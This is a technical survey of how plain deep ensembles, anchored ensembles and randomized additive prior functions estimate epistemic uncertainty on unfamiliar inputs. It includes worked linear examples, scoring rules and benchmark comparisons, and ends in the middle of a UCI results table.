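# Random prior functions compared with plain deep ensembles: uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs

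## Ensembles, disagreement and how uncertainty is scored

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks trained on the same task and data, differing only in the random numbers used in training. Users average the networks' predictions to get a better answer and treat the spread of those predictions as a measure of uncertainty. Random prior functions, a 2018 modification, pair each network with a second network whose random weights are never trained, and add the two outputs to make the prediction. This is meant to keep the ensemble's predictions different from one another on inputs unlike anything in the training data, where a plain ensemble's predictions may or may not spread out.

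Such a measure is needed because of how a single network computes its confidence. A classifier computes one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Given a letter of the alphabet, a network trained on handwritten digits still has to divide all its probability among ten digits, and its training doesn't determine how. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, point out that the usual training objectives calibrate these probabilities only for inputs like the training data and leave them uncontrolled elsewhere. Often nearly all the probability goes to one class. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, describes highly confident wrong answers as a common result on out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike the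 training data.

Training pushes every member of an ensemble towards the same answers on the training data. Their answers are free to vary away from that data, so members that started from different weights can make very different predictions there. Disagreement is the spread of the members' predictions at one input, and a large spread suggests that the data did not determine the answer. A system can use disagreement to decide when to hand a decision to a human, but it will miss some errors because members sometimes agree and are all wrong.

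### Missing knowledge and outcome noise

Uncertainty about a prediction can come from noise in the outcome (aleatoric uncertainty) or from lack of data (epistemic uncertainty), and only the epistemic part shrinks with more data. For example, a commuter who has taken the same bus for years still cannot predict its arrival to the minute, because traffic varies. This uncertainty is aleatoric. A first-time visitor who does not know whether the bus runs every ten minutes or every hour has epistemic uncertainty, which a few days of waiting at the stop would resolve.

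Disagreement is an attempt to measure only the epistemic part. If a photograph is so blurred that every member gives 50% to "cat" and 50% to "dog", the averaged prediction is as uncertain as it can be, but the disagreement is zero. The split between the two kinds of uncertainty is less clear than in the bus stop example. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either kind depending on the model and its inputs. For example, a commuter with a live traffic feed could learn to predict part of what used to be noise.

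### The plain design and three alternatives

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) set out the standard recipe for the plain deep ensemble, or seed ensemble. The networks (five by default) each start from their own random weights and train independently on the whole training set, shuffled in a different order for each. Lakshminarayanan et al. also tried bootstrapping, in which each network trains on its own resample of the data, but it made the results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points, and deep networks generally do better with more data.

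On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, going from one network to five cut the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1%, and adding five more cut it by only another 0.4 points. To test unfamiliar inputs, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on the MNIST digits and tested them on letters. Larger ensembles spread their averaged predictions more evenly over the ten digits. The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like the digit 1.

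Three alternatives change where the uncertainty comes from. The additive prior, from *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), gives each member its own fixed random network and adds that network's output to the member's, both in training and in use. The anchored ensemble, from *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2018), pulls each member's weights towards that member's own random draw, rather than towards zero as ordinary weight decay does. *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* (2020) analysed the copying error, which is the error that remains at an input after one network has trained to reproduce a fixed random one.

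### Scores for one input at a time

In regression, where the answer is a number, each member can output a mean and a variance. The ensemble's total variance is then the sum of two terms:

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

The first term estimates outcome noise, and the second is the disagreement. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) kept extreme values of two input features out of training and used them as test data. On California housing data, the disagreement of a seed ensemble rose from 0.001 to 0.386, while the noise term rose only from 0.010 to 0.031. On a diabetes data set, the disagreement rose only from 0.000 to 0.001, so ensemble members can evidently still agree closely on inputs outside the training range.

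A variance has no correct value to check it against, so comparisons rely on other scores as well. The commonest is the negative log-likelihood: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A probability of 0.9 for the true class costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. For a regression model that outputs a mean μ and variance σ², the cost of an outcome y is, up to a constant,

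½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / 2σ²

so a small variance makes a miss expensive, and a large one costs something even when the mean is right. One drawback is that a few outcomes with tiny predicted probabilities can dominate the average. Another is that the score needs a true answer, and a letter has none among the ten digits.

Researchers measure the share of unfamiliar inputs on which a model's confidence exceeds a threshold such as 0.9. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to the most likely class. A lower share is better, but a model with low confidence on every input would get a perfect score, so researchers should also report the share for familiar inputs.

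AUROC does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that an uncertainty score ranks a random unfamiliar input above a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two familiar inputs score 0.1 and 0.3 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.2 and 0.4, three of the four familiar-unfamiliar pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.75. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, multiplying every disagreement by ten would not change it, but could greatly worsen the negative log-likelihood of a regression model whose predicted variance includes that disagreement.

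### Scores for several inputs together

A marginal prediction concerns one input. A joint prediction gives a single probability for the outcomes at several inputs together. To get one from an ensemble, multiply the probabilities within each member and only then average over the M members:

P(y₁, y₂) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y₁ | x₁) · pₘ(y₂ | x₂)

Take two mushrooms and two ensembles, A and B, of two members each. Every member gives a probability that each mushroom is poisonous.

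| | Member 1 (first, second mushroom) | Member 2 (first, second mushroom) | Marginal prediction | Both poisonous | Exactly one | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble A | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Ensemble B | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.09 |

A and B have identical marginal predictions and the same disagreement at each mushroom, a variance of 0.16. But learning that the first mushroom is poisonous raises the probability that the second is poisonous from 0.5 to 0.82 under A and lowers it to 0.18 under B. If both are poisonous, the joint negative log-likelihood is 0.89 for A and 2.41 for B. This difference does not appear in any score computed on single inputs.

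The best decision can depend on whether predictions are joint or marginal. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a service that recommends two films to a customer who belongs to one of two equally likely types, without knowing which. One type will almost certainly enjoy the first film and dislike the second, and the other type the reverse, so the customer has a marginal probability of 0.5 of enjoying each film. For two blander films, the probability is 0.62 each. A service that relied on marginal predictions would recommend the bland pair, with a chance above 10% that the customer likes neither. The joint prediction shows that the customer will almost certainly like one of the first two films, so a service that used it would recommend those instead.

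Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) prove in *Epistemic Neural Networks* that a model with a small marginal loss can still lead to choices no better than random guessing in some decision problems, whereas a small joint loss guarantees near-optimal choices in any problem that depends on the predicted outcomes. The first result shows only that such problems exist, not how common they are in practice. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) reports that additive priors greatly improve joint predictions.

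Regret measures the quality of an algorithm's decisions. In a bandit problem, an algorithm chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards, and its regret is the reward it loses compared with always taking the best option. If the best option gives an average reward of 0.7, choosing one that averages 0.5 for ten rounds adds 2 to the regret. Thompson sampling with an ensemble draws one member at random and acts as if that member were right. When members disagree about which option is best, the algorithm tries different options, but it may never try one that every member wrongly rates as poor. Regret depends on the whole algorithm, including how well it predicts on average, so lower regret is only indirect evidence of better uncertainty estimates.

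### How the seed ensemble became the baseline

Much of the seed ensemble's reputation comes from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), which compared ten-member ensembles with six other methods on images, newsgroup texts and advertising clicks. The paper focused mainly on shifted data, such as photographs under 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths each. Ensembles did best on most measures, and five members gave most of the benefit. Extra parameters did not explain the result, since doubling a single network's filters did not help under medium or strong shift.

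MNIST was the exception: a form of approximate Bayesian training did best under shift, and most methods gave high-confidence predictions on wholly unfamiliar images. The benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues made the seed ensemble the method to beat, but it did not include additive priors or anchored ensembles.

Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the "de facto gold standard", but say their lead narrows once the individual members are well calibrated. They rate anchored ensembles slightly lower, inferring this from the method's structure because direct benchmarks are scarce. In *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), an ensemble of vision transformers, a newer type of image network, reached 82.2% accuracy on ImageNet, against 80.7% for a single one. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports a smaller benefit on graph-structured data, where ensembles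 raised the likelihood of test labels by less than 1%, compared with roughly 20% on classic image benchmarks.

### Good uncertainty can be a poor detector

D'Angelo and Henning dispute the assumption behind tests on unfamiliar inputs, which is that sound epistemic uncertainty is high on those inputs. They study Bayesian neural networks, which start from a probability distribution over weights (the prior), update it on the data, and predict with all the weight settings that remain plausible. Disagreement among the predictions from those settings is the textbook form of epistemic uncertainty.

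Suppose only two hypotheses are possible, g and h, and they give different values at every input. Data generated by g in one limited region then rule out h. Epistemic uncertainty vanishes everywhere, including far outside that region, which is correct under these assumptions. A detector that relies on epistemic uncertainty would therefore never flag an input as unfamiliar.

Real networks can represent far more than two functions, so we can conclude little about them from the thought experiment alone. D'Angelo and Henning therefore examined infinitely wide networks, for which the Bayesian calculation can be exact. They found that the outcome depended on the prior. With some priors, uncertainty starts high everywhere and falls only near the data, as a detector needs. With the prior implied by ReLU networks, a very common type, uncertainty followed the data much less closely. In one test on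 handwritten digits, the most uncertain familiar digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing. Since these are the two extreme cases, they show only that the two groups' uncertainties overlap.

A more accurate prior can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. On data with a known repeating pattern, a prior limited to periodic functions had a lower error on withheld points than a general-purpose prior (0.014 against 0.029, with wide margins on both), but its uncertainty no longer showed where the data ended. How much an ensemble's members disagree beyond the data likewise depends on the starting weights, anchors or added random networks that its designer set up before training.

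## How seeds, anchors and added random networks create disagreement

In a seed ensemble, disagreement away from the data comes from the starting weights, the order of the data, and how the architecture and training method extrapolate. Anchors and additive priors add another source of randomness, whose size and shape the designer can choose.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ian Osband, John Aslanides and Albin Cassirer, gives a training rule for each of these two designs. For each ensemble member, both rules first add fresh noise to every target y, giving ỹ, and draw a set of weights θ̃ from the prior.

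The anchoring rule chooses the weights θ that minimise

Σᵢ (ỹᵢ − f_θ(xᵢ))² + (σ²/τ²) ‖θ − θ̃‖²

The additive rule chooses the θ that minimise

Σᵢ (ỹᵢ − f_θ̃(xᵢ) − f_θ(xᵢ))² + (σ²/τ²) ‖θ‖²

and then predicts with the sum f_θ̃ + f_θ.

Here σ² is the variance of the outcome noise and τ² is the variance of the prior. The sum over data points measures how badly the member fits its noisy targets, and the last term penalizes the weights. In the additive rule this penalty is ordinary weight decay, applied only to the trained network f_θ and not to the fixed random network f_θ̃. Noisier data or a narrower prior strengthens the penalty under either rule.

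Suppose the target at some training input is 5. If a member's fixed network outputs 3 there, its trained network has to learn to output 2. If another member's fixed network outputs −1, its trained network has to learn to output 6. Both members then predict about 5. Far from the training data, no target forces the trained networks to compensate for the different outputs of the fixed networks.

### The training procedure

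Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer turn the additive rule into a procedure for deep networks, which they call Algorithm 1. The user supplies the data, a loss function, a network architecture, the number of members, a way of adding noise to the data, and a distribution of prior functions. Each member then goes through these steps:

1. Draw starting weights for the trainable network, using a standard recipe (Glorot initialisation) that scales them to the size of each layer.
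2. Make the member's own version of the data, by adding Gaussian noise to the targets or by bootstrapping.
3. Draw the member's prior function. In their experiments this is another network with random weights.
4. Train by gradient descent to reduce the loss of the sum of the two networks on the member's data, changing only the trainable weights.
5. Keep the sum as the member's prediction function.

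The trainable network's starting weights and the prior function come from separate draws, so a designer can enlarge the prior without changing those weights. The algorithm as written omits the additive rule's weight penalty. Unless the user adds one to the loss, only gradient descent limits how far the trained network moves beyond what the data require.

Step 2 needs a different form in classification because Gaussian noise can't be added to a class label. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) instead gives each training example a random weight of 0 or 2, drawn separately for each member and fixed throughout training. This kind of noise cannot replace the prior function. If every target so far has been zero, every resampled or reweighted version of the data also contains only zeros, so nothing in the data trains any member to predict anything else.

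### A check on linear models

For a linear model, f_θ(x) = xᵀθ, Bayes' rule gives the posterior (the distribution of weights that remain plausible after the data) as an exact formula. If X is the matrix of training inputs and I the identity matrix, the posterior covariance is A⁻¹, where

A = XᵀX/σ² + I/τ²

The anchoring rule also has an exact solution:

θ = A⁻¹ (Xᵀỹ/σ² + θ̃/τ²)

The average of this over the random draws is the posterior mean. The spread comes from the two random terms in the brackets. The noise in the targets contributes a covariance of XᵀX/σ², and the draw from the prior contributes I/τ². These sum to A, so the covariance of θ is A⁻¹AA⁻¹ = A⁻¹, which is the posterior covariance.

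In a linear model, the additive rule gives the same answer as the anchoring rule. Adding two functions is the same as adding their weights, so the total weights are w = θ̃ + θ. The penalty ‖θ‖² then equals ‖w − θ̃‖², which is the anchoring penalty.

Each member is therefore one independent draw from the exact posterior. A small ensemble still gives a rough estimate of the posterior's spread. With five members, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a third.

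This algebra does not apply to deep networks, where the solution has no such formula and adding two functions is not the same as adding their weights. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer call the linear result a "sanity check" rather than "a certificate of correctness". Failing the check is a reason to doubt a method, though passing it does not guarantee that the method works in deep networks.

### A model with two weights

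A simple example is a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose we have nine observations, all at x = (1, 0), with an average target of 2. Each observation is a noisy reading of w₁, so the data contain no information about w₂. Let the noise variance and the prior variance of each weight be 1.

The correct posterior for w₁ comes from adding precisions, where precision is one divided by variance. The nine observations contribute 9 and the prior contributes 1, so the posterior variance is 1/10 and the standard deviation is 0.316. The posterior mean is 18/10 = 1.8. The posterior for w₂ is the same as its prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

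In a seed ensemble trained without weight decay, gradient descent takes w₁ to 2 from any starting point. Changing w₂ doesn't affect the training error, so w₂ stays where it started. If the starting weights have standard deviation 1, the trained weights have standard deviation 0 across members along the seen direction and 1 along the unseen one.

If we then add weight decay with a strength that matches the prior, every member reaches w₁ = 1.8. The data don't constrain w₂, so the penalty pulls it to zero, and the members end up identical.

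With anchors and the original targets, a member ends at w₁ = (18 + θ̃₁)/10 and w₂ = θ̃₂. A member anchored at (−1, 0.5) reaches (1.7, 0.5), and one anchored at (1, −1.5) reaches (1.9, −1.5). Their anchors differed by 2 along the seen direction, but the trained members differ by only 0.2. With an additive prior drawn at (−1, 0.5), the trained part learns 2.7 along the seen direction and 0 along the unseen one, so the sum is also (1.7, 0.5).

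Finally, adding noise of variance 1 to each of the nine targets raises the variance of their sum by 9, so the variance of w₁ across members becomes (9 + 1)/10² = 0.1, the correct value.

| Training method | Standard deviation, seen direction | Standard deviation, unseen direction |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds, no weight decay | 0 | 1 |
| Seeds, weight decay | 0 | 0 |
| Anchors or additive prior, original targets | 0.1 | 1 |
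| Anchors or additive prior, noisy targets | 0.316 | 1 |
| Exact posterior | 0.316 | 1 |

The two seed ensembles start from the same random weights, but only the one trained with weight decay collapses, so the collapse comes from weight decay and not from relying on seeds alone. Stopping early would preserve part of the original spread, because weight decay takes time to remove it.

The table's first row shows 1 only because we chose starting weights with the same spread as the prior. With a starting standard deviation of 0.1, the ensemble would show a tenth of the correct spread. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) shows that, in general, if a linear model's starting weights have standard deviation α and the prior has τ, the ensemble misjudges the epistemic variance by a factor of (α/τ)², which can be arbitrarily large or small. Engineers usually choose α to make training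 stable, so it need not reflect anyone's beliefs about the unseen direction.

### When different seeds reach the same answer

Dwaracherla and colleagues prove a more general form of this collapse. In linear regression, if the members use neither random priors nor noisy targets, the data alone determine every member's weights. The loss is strictly convex, so it has a single minimum, and training takes every member there from any start. The proof relies on a matrix inverse that exists only if the data or the penalty constrain every direction in weight space. The two-weight model without weight decay fails that condition. Its loss has a line of minima, and members end at different points along it.

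Deep networks have losses with many low points, so the proposition does not apply to them. Dwaracherla and colleagues concede that the linear case may look contrived for this reason. They found that ensembles of neural networks differing only in their starting weights did improve on a single network.

Different weights do not guarantee different predictions, though. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the function. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* found members with different weights that computed nearly the same function, which the paper calls "epistemic collapse". Their disagreement was well below the estimated outcome noise, whereas earlier work on regression in computer vision had found disagreement about five times the noise. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but non-convexity clearly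 isn't enough to keep members' predictions different.

### Is seed variation epistemic uncertainty?

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, give the strongest recent evidence in favour of seeds. They measure epistemic uncertainty as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes, and the difference is zero when all members agree.

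To find out how much of this quantity comes from randomness in training and how much from the particular sample of data, they made several copies of each training set, gave the examples in each copy random positive weights, and trained an ensemble on each copy. Three of the four tasks used 25 copies and 25 networks per copy, or 625 networks per task. ImageNet used ten copies and ten networks per copy. Differences between networks trained on the same copy come from the seed, while differences between the average predictions for different copies come from the data.

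| Task | Data part relative to training part | Ordinary seed ensemble relative to training part | Rank correlation of the seed ensemble with the training part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

The first two number columns are slopes of fitted lines. By these slopes, the data part on CIFAR-10 was about 11% of the size of the training part, so training randomness made up roughly 90% of the total. On skin lesions, it made up roughly 60%. The skin lesion task had only 900 training images and used small networks on top of a pretrained feature extractor. An ordinary seed ensemble, trained on the full data, closely reproduced the training part, both in size and in how it ranked the test inputs.

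Jain and Bates think seed ensembles capture most of the epistemic uncertainty, because they prove that their bootstrap estimate approaches the Bayesian value as the data grow. But the proof assumes that each run finds the best-fitting parameters and that different parameters always give different predictions. They acknowledge that these assumptions are tenuous for deep networks. If both held, then with enough data every seed would lead to the same network and the training part would vanish. The theorem therefore can't justify counting the training part as epistemic uncertainty, even though that part is the larger one in all four experiments.

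*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* concludes nearly the opposite, that seed disagreement tracks the optimisation procedure and not epistemic uncertainty. The conflict is partly about definitions. If epistemic uncertainty includes not knowing which of several well-fitting networks a training run will produce, seed disagreement measures it directly. If it means the spread of a posterior under a stated prior, the two-weight model shows that seed disagreement can be wrong by any factor. The second definition seems more useful for unfamiliar inputs, where the spread should reflect what could be true and not how the starting weights were scaled.

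Seed ensembles are also exactly Bayesian in one sense. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) considers a prior, learned from the data, that puts all its weight on parameters with the best possible fit. Because these parameters all fit equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged, so the posterior is the same as the prior. A seed ensemble whose members all reach the best fit is one such distribution.

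In the two-weight model without weight decay, every pair (2, w₂) fits equally well. The argument therefore applies both to an ensemble whose values of w₂ are spread over a thousand units and to one whose values are all zero. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues note that their result does not show which of these priors gives the best uncertainty estimates. It gives a Bayesian interpretation of averaging the members, but does not determine how much they disagree.

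### Biases of anchored ensembles

Anchored ensembles, as defined by Tim Pearce and colleagues in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, use random anchors but leave the targets unchanged. In the two-weight model, this gives a spread of 0.1 along the seen direction, compared with 0.316 for the posterior. Pearce and colleagues worked out how much this approximation differs from the posterior in general, assuming that the prior and the likelihood (how well each setting of the weights fits the data) are both normal distributions over the weights.

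The average comes out right, but the variance is generally too small. If Σ_post and Σ_prior are the posterior and prior covariances, the members' covariance is

Σ_post Σ_prior⁻¹ Σ_post

If the prior variance is 1 and the weights do not interact, an anchored ensemble has variance v² when the posterior variance is v. A posterior variance of 0.9 becomes 0.81, and one of 0.1 becomes 0.01. The ensemble variance equals the posterior variance only when v = 0, because the data determine the weight completely, or when v = 1, because the data provide no information about it.

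Correlations between weights come out too strong. If two weights each have posterior variance 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives variances of 0.31 and a correlation of 0.8. Pearce and colleagues prove this bias for models with two weights and a prior with equal variance in every direction, and their numerical examples suggest that it holds for larger models too.

The spread is exactly right for weights that have no effect on the training error, whatever the shape of the likelihood. Pearce and colleagues call these weights extrapolation parameters. In a network trained on MNIST digits, for example, they include the weights attached to corner pixels that are blank in every training image. Ordinary weight decay would pull all of these weights to zero, but anchors keep them different across ensemble members, so the members respond differently to a test image with ink in those pixels.

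These biases matter less for spotting unfamiliar inputs than the theorems might suggest. In the two-weight model, the spread along the unseen direction is 10 times the spread along the seen direction for the anchored ensemble and about 3 times for the posterior, so a detector would still rank the two directions correctly. The effect on prediction is also small in this model. With an outcome noise of 1, the total predicted variance along the seen direction is 1.01 when it should be 1.1. The shortfall matters more where noise is low but there are still too few data to determine the answer.

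A wider prior could in principle make up for the missing target noise. Pearce and colleagues derive the anchor distribution that would give the exact posterior. In the two-weight model, it has variance 10 along the seen direction and 1 along the unseen one. Setting it would require knowing in advance how much the data constrain each direction, which is infeasible in all but the simplest models.

Using one larger variance for all directions doesn't work either. A variance of 10 corrects the standard deviation in the seen direction to 0.316 but inflates it to 3.16 in the unseen direction, where 1 is correct. Dwaracherla and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error that remains with the best single variance, as long as the ensemble's average stays correct. In the two-weight model, the best single variance is 5.5, which gives standard deviations of about 0.23 and 2.35. The bound falls to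 zero when the data are equally informative in all directions. Target noise also becomes unnecessary when the outcomes have almost no noise.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to real networks. Pearce and colleagues argue that the exact cases partly occur in them. Some hidden units stay inactive over the whole range of the data, which makes their outgoing weights extrapolation parameters. Other pairs of units switch on between the same two data points, so the data fix only a combination of their outgoing weights. To test the normal assumption, they varied single weights of trained networks while freezing the rest, and found roughly normal likelihoods. This is weak support because varying one weight at a time doesn't show how weights interact or how ensemble members settle in different minima of the loss. A correct spread for one weight also doesn't ensure a correct spread for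 a prediction that depends on many weights.

### Why put the prior on outputs?

Additive priors and anchors are identical in the linear theory, so the theory gives no reason to prefer additive priors. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer expected additive priors to work better in deep networks for reasons outside that theory.

A network may have millions of weights but only a few outputs, and beliefs about a problem usually concern the outputs. A penalty on moving the weights controls the outputs only indirectly. For example, in a tiny network that computes a·b·x, moving both weights from 2 to 2.1 changes the slope by 0.41, while moving both from 0.1 to 0.2 changes it by 0.03, even though the penalty for the two moves is the same.

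Starting weights are already chosen to make gradient descent work well. If the same draw also has to express prior beliefs, the best scale for one purpose may be bad for the other. A separate fixed network removes this conflict. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer also hypothesise that weight decay may have little effect on the outputs of large networks, and that gradient descent on an additive network may regularise those outputs better.

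"Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning" found that additive priors did better than anchors in exploration experiments, but each anchored network in the main comparison started training from its own anchor. Pearce and colleagues later found that anchored ensembles did better when the starting weights and the anchors were drawn separately. Some of the advantage of additive priors may therefore come from keeping the starting weights separate from the prior, which anchored ensembles can also do.

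### How the trained part can undo the prior

Adding a random function does not guarantee disagreement far from the data, because the trained network also produces some output there. Suppose one member's fixed function is p(x) = 3x, and the data say that the answer is 0 at x = 1 and at x = 2. The trained network has to learn −3 and −6 at those points. At x = 10, the member's prediction depends on how the trained network continues:

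| Trained network beyond the data | Its output at x = 10 | Fixed function at x = 10 | Member's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to zero | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Levels off at −6 | −6 | 30 | 24 |
| Continues in a straight line | −30 | 30 | 0 |
| Bends downwards, to −50 | −50 | 30 | −20 |

If every member's prior has a different slope and every trained network continues in a straight line, all members predict 0 everywhere and the priors no longer create disagreement. This is correct if the true function must be a straight line through the origin, since the data then determine it, but it is false confidence if the function could bend after x = 2. The loss does not prevent such a cancellation. A trainable network with the same architecture as the fixed one could in principle cancel it at every input by copying its weights and flipping the sign of the last layer.

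For very wide networks, theory describes the trained part exactly. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, start from a known result about networks trained to convergence with squared error. Let s be the member's function before training, including any fixed function added to it, and let X and y be the training inputs and targets. As the width goes to infinity, the trained member becomes

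f(x) = G(x)y + [s(x) − G(x)s(X)]

The factor G(x) gives the share of a correction at each training input that carries over to x. It comes from the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a training step at one input changes the output at another. The term G(x)y is the same for every member, so all the disagreement comes from the bracketed term. That term is the member's initial function at x minus the network's extrapolation to x from that function's values at the training inputs.

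Suppose there is one training input, and the members' initial functions have variance 1 both there and at x, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two values. If training corrects each member at x by g times its correction at the training input, the remaining variance at x is 1 + g² − g. The correct posterior variance is 0.75, which requires g = 0.5. Any other g gives a larger variance, such as 1 for g = 0 or g = 1, and 3 for g = 2. So in this example, poor extrapolation makes the members disagree too much. They can agree closely only if the initial functions' values at the two inputs are strongly correlated, as they are for straight lines through the origin.

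The same formula explains why an ordinary seed ensemble of very wide networks does not sample a Bayesian posterior. The correlations in the starting functions differ from those that determine how corrections at training points carry over to other inputs. He et al. fix this by adding a fixed random function to each member, which supplies exactly the variance that the starting function lacks. To build it, they draw a second set of random weights, set those of the last layer to zero, and multiply the rest by the gradient of the network's output at the start of training. In the infinite-width limit, each trained member is a sample from a true posterior, and the ensemble makes more cautious predictions than a plain one.

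The independent random network in Algorithm 1 is not matched to the trained network in this way, so the disagreement it creates between ensemble members has no such guarantee. Even with matching, the guarantee is exact only at infinite width. In networks of ordinary size, the way corrections carry over to other inputs changes during training, so how much of the prior remains at a given input has to be measured experimentally.

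## Regression problems with regions that have no data

Small regression problems make it easy to see how much ensemble members still disagree away from the data. With a single input, researchers can plot every member's predictions. If they also choose the true function, they can measure the ensemble's error where it had no data.

### Eleven points on a line

The appendix to *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* contains a simple test of what ensembles predict to the left and right of the data. The inputs are eleven evenly spaced points from −1 to 1. The target is 0 at the first ten points and 5 at the last, x = 1. Each ensemble member is a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units.

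The seed ensemble fits the points exactly, and its members make almost identical predictions on both sides of them. The bootstrapped ensemble's predictions vary widely on the right but hardly at all on the left. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer report that either kind of prior, anchors or an added random network, provides the missing uncertainty.

Bootstrapping works on the right because the members are trained on different data there. If each member draws eleven points with replacement, about 35% of members never draw the last point. Those members have only zeros to fit, so they predict roughly zero on the right too. A member that draws both of the last two points must rise from 0 to 5 between x = 0.8 and x = 1, and extending that line straight gives 30 at x = 2. On the left, all the nearby targets are zero, so every member learns to predict zero there whichever points it draws.

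The test has no true function, so we can't use it to judge how wide the predictions should be. Someone who expects the function to stay flat after ten zeros in a row would accept the bootstrapped ensemble's confidence on the left. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer were instead concerned with an agent that has only ever seen zero reward and still needs to consider that an untried action might produce a reward.

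The spread of a seed ensemble can depend on the scale of the starting weights, as the two-weight model showed, so the test also doesn't show that seed ensembles always collapse. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* confirms this dependence experimentally in a linear model with 60 weights and 20 data points, which leaves at least 40 directions without data. The experiment used ensembles of 256 members and varied the starting scale by a factor of about 300. The variance at an input away from the data grew with the square of that scale, as the theory predicts, with a median error of 1.9%. It matched the true epistemic variance only where the starting scale equaled the prior's.

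### Anchored ensembles against an exact reference

*Uncertainty in Neural Networks* compares ensembles with a Gaussian process, which treats the function's values at all inputs as jointly normal, so that a formula gives the exact Bayesian posterior. Pearce and colleagues chose the Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide ReLU network, so its predictions are those of exact inference in such a network.

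Their toy problem has 20 evenly spaced inputs between −1.5 and 1.5. The targets follow sin(2x) plus noise with standard deviation 0.2, and the rightmost target is a further 0.4 too low, which makes it a slight outlier. Each ensemble has ten networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The three ensembles differ only in their penalty on the weights:

- With no penalty, the members make diverse predictions but overfit the noisy points.
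- With ordinary weight decay, the members move towards the same solution and lose much of their diversity.
- With anchors, the predictions closely resemble those of the Gaussian process.

The unpenalised ensemble is a seed ensemble, but unlike in the eleven-point test, its members' predictions stayed different from one another. The two experiments used different data, network sizes and starting weights, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

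A second toy problem has six data points that follow x sin(5x), with gaps between −0.8 and −0.1 and between 0.2 and 0.6. As Pearce and colleagues increased the anchored ensemble from 3 to 20 networks, its predictions moved closer to those of the Gaussian process, although a small difference remained.

To measure the difference on real data, they trained on half of the Boston housing data set and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two methods' predictions on the other half. This divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical. They varied the network width from 4 to 1,024 units and the ensemble size from 3 to 40 networks, with ten runs of each. The divergence fell as either width or ensemble size increased, but it was still above zero with 40 networks of 1,024 units.

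Some error is unavoidable with 40 samples, even if they come from the exact posterior. Pearce and colleagues therefore also computed the divergence for samples drawn from the Gaussian process, to show the best achievable result. The anchored ensemble also underestimates the variance, which is likely another source of error and one that adding networks would not correct.

### Standard benchmarks

Pearce and colleagues also tested anchored ensembles on ten regression data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection that researchers often use for benchmarks. They used five networks, each with one hidden layer, usually of 50 units. They took the seed ensemble's scores from Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. The table gives negative log-likelihoods, for which lower is better, with standard errors for the two ensembles.

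| Data set | Estimated noise variance | Seed ensemble | Anchored ensemble | Single network, constant variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.0000001 | 1.38 ± 0.22 | 0.96 ± 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Naval | 0.0000001 | −5.63 ± 0.05 | −7.17 ± 0.03 | −6.58 |
| Yacht | 0.0000001 | 1.18 ± 0.21 | 0.37 ± 0.08 | 1.50 |
| Kin8nm | 0.02 | −1.20 ± 0.02 | −1.09 ± 0.01 | −1.17 |
| Power | 0.05 | 2.79 ± 0.04 | 2.83 ± 0.01 | 2.86 |
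| Concrete | 0.05 | 3.06 ± 0.18 | 2.97 ± 0.02 | 3.08 |
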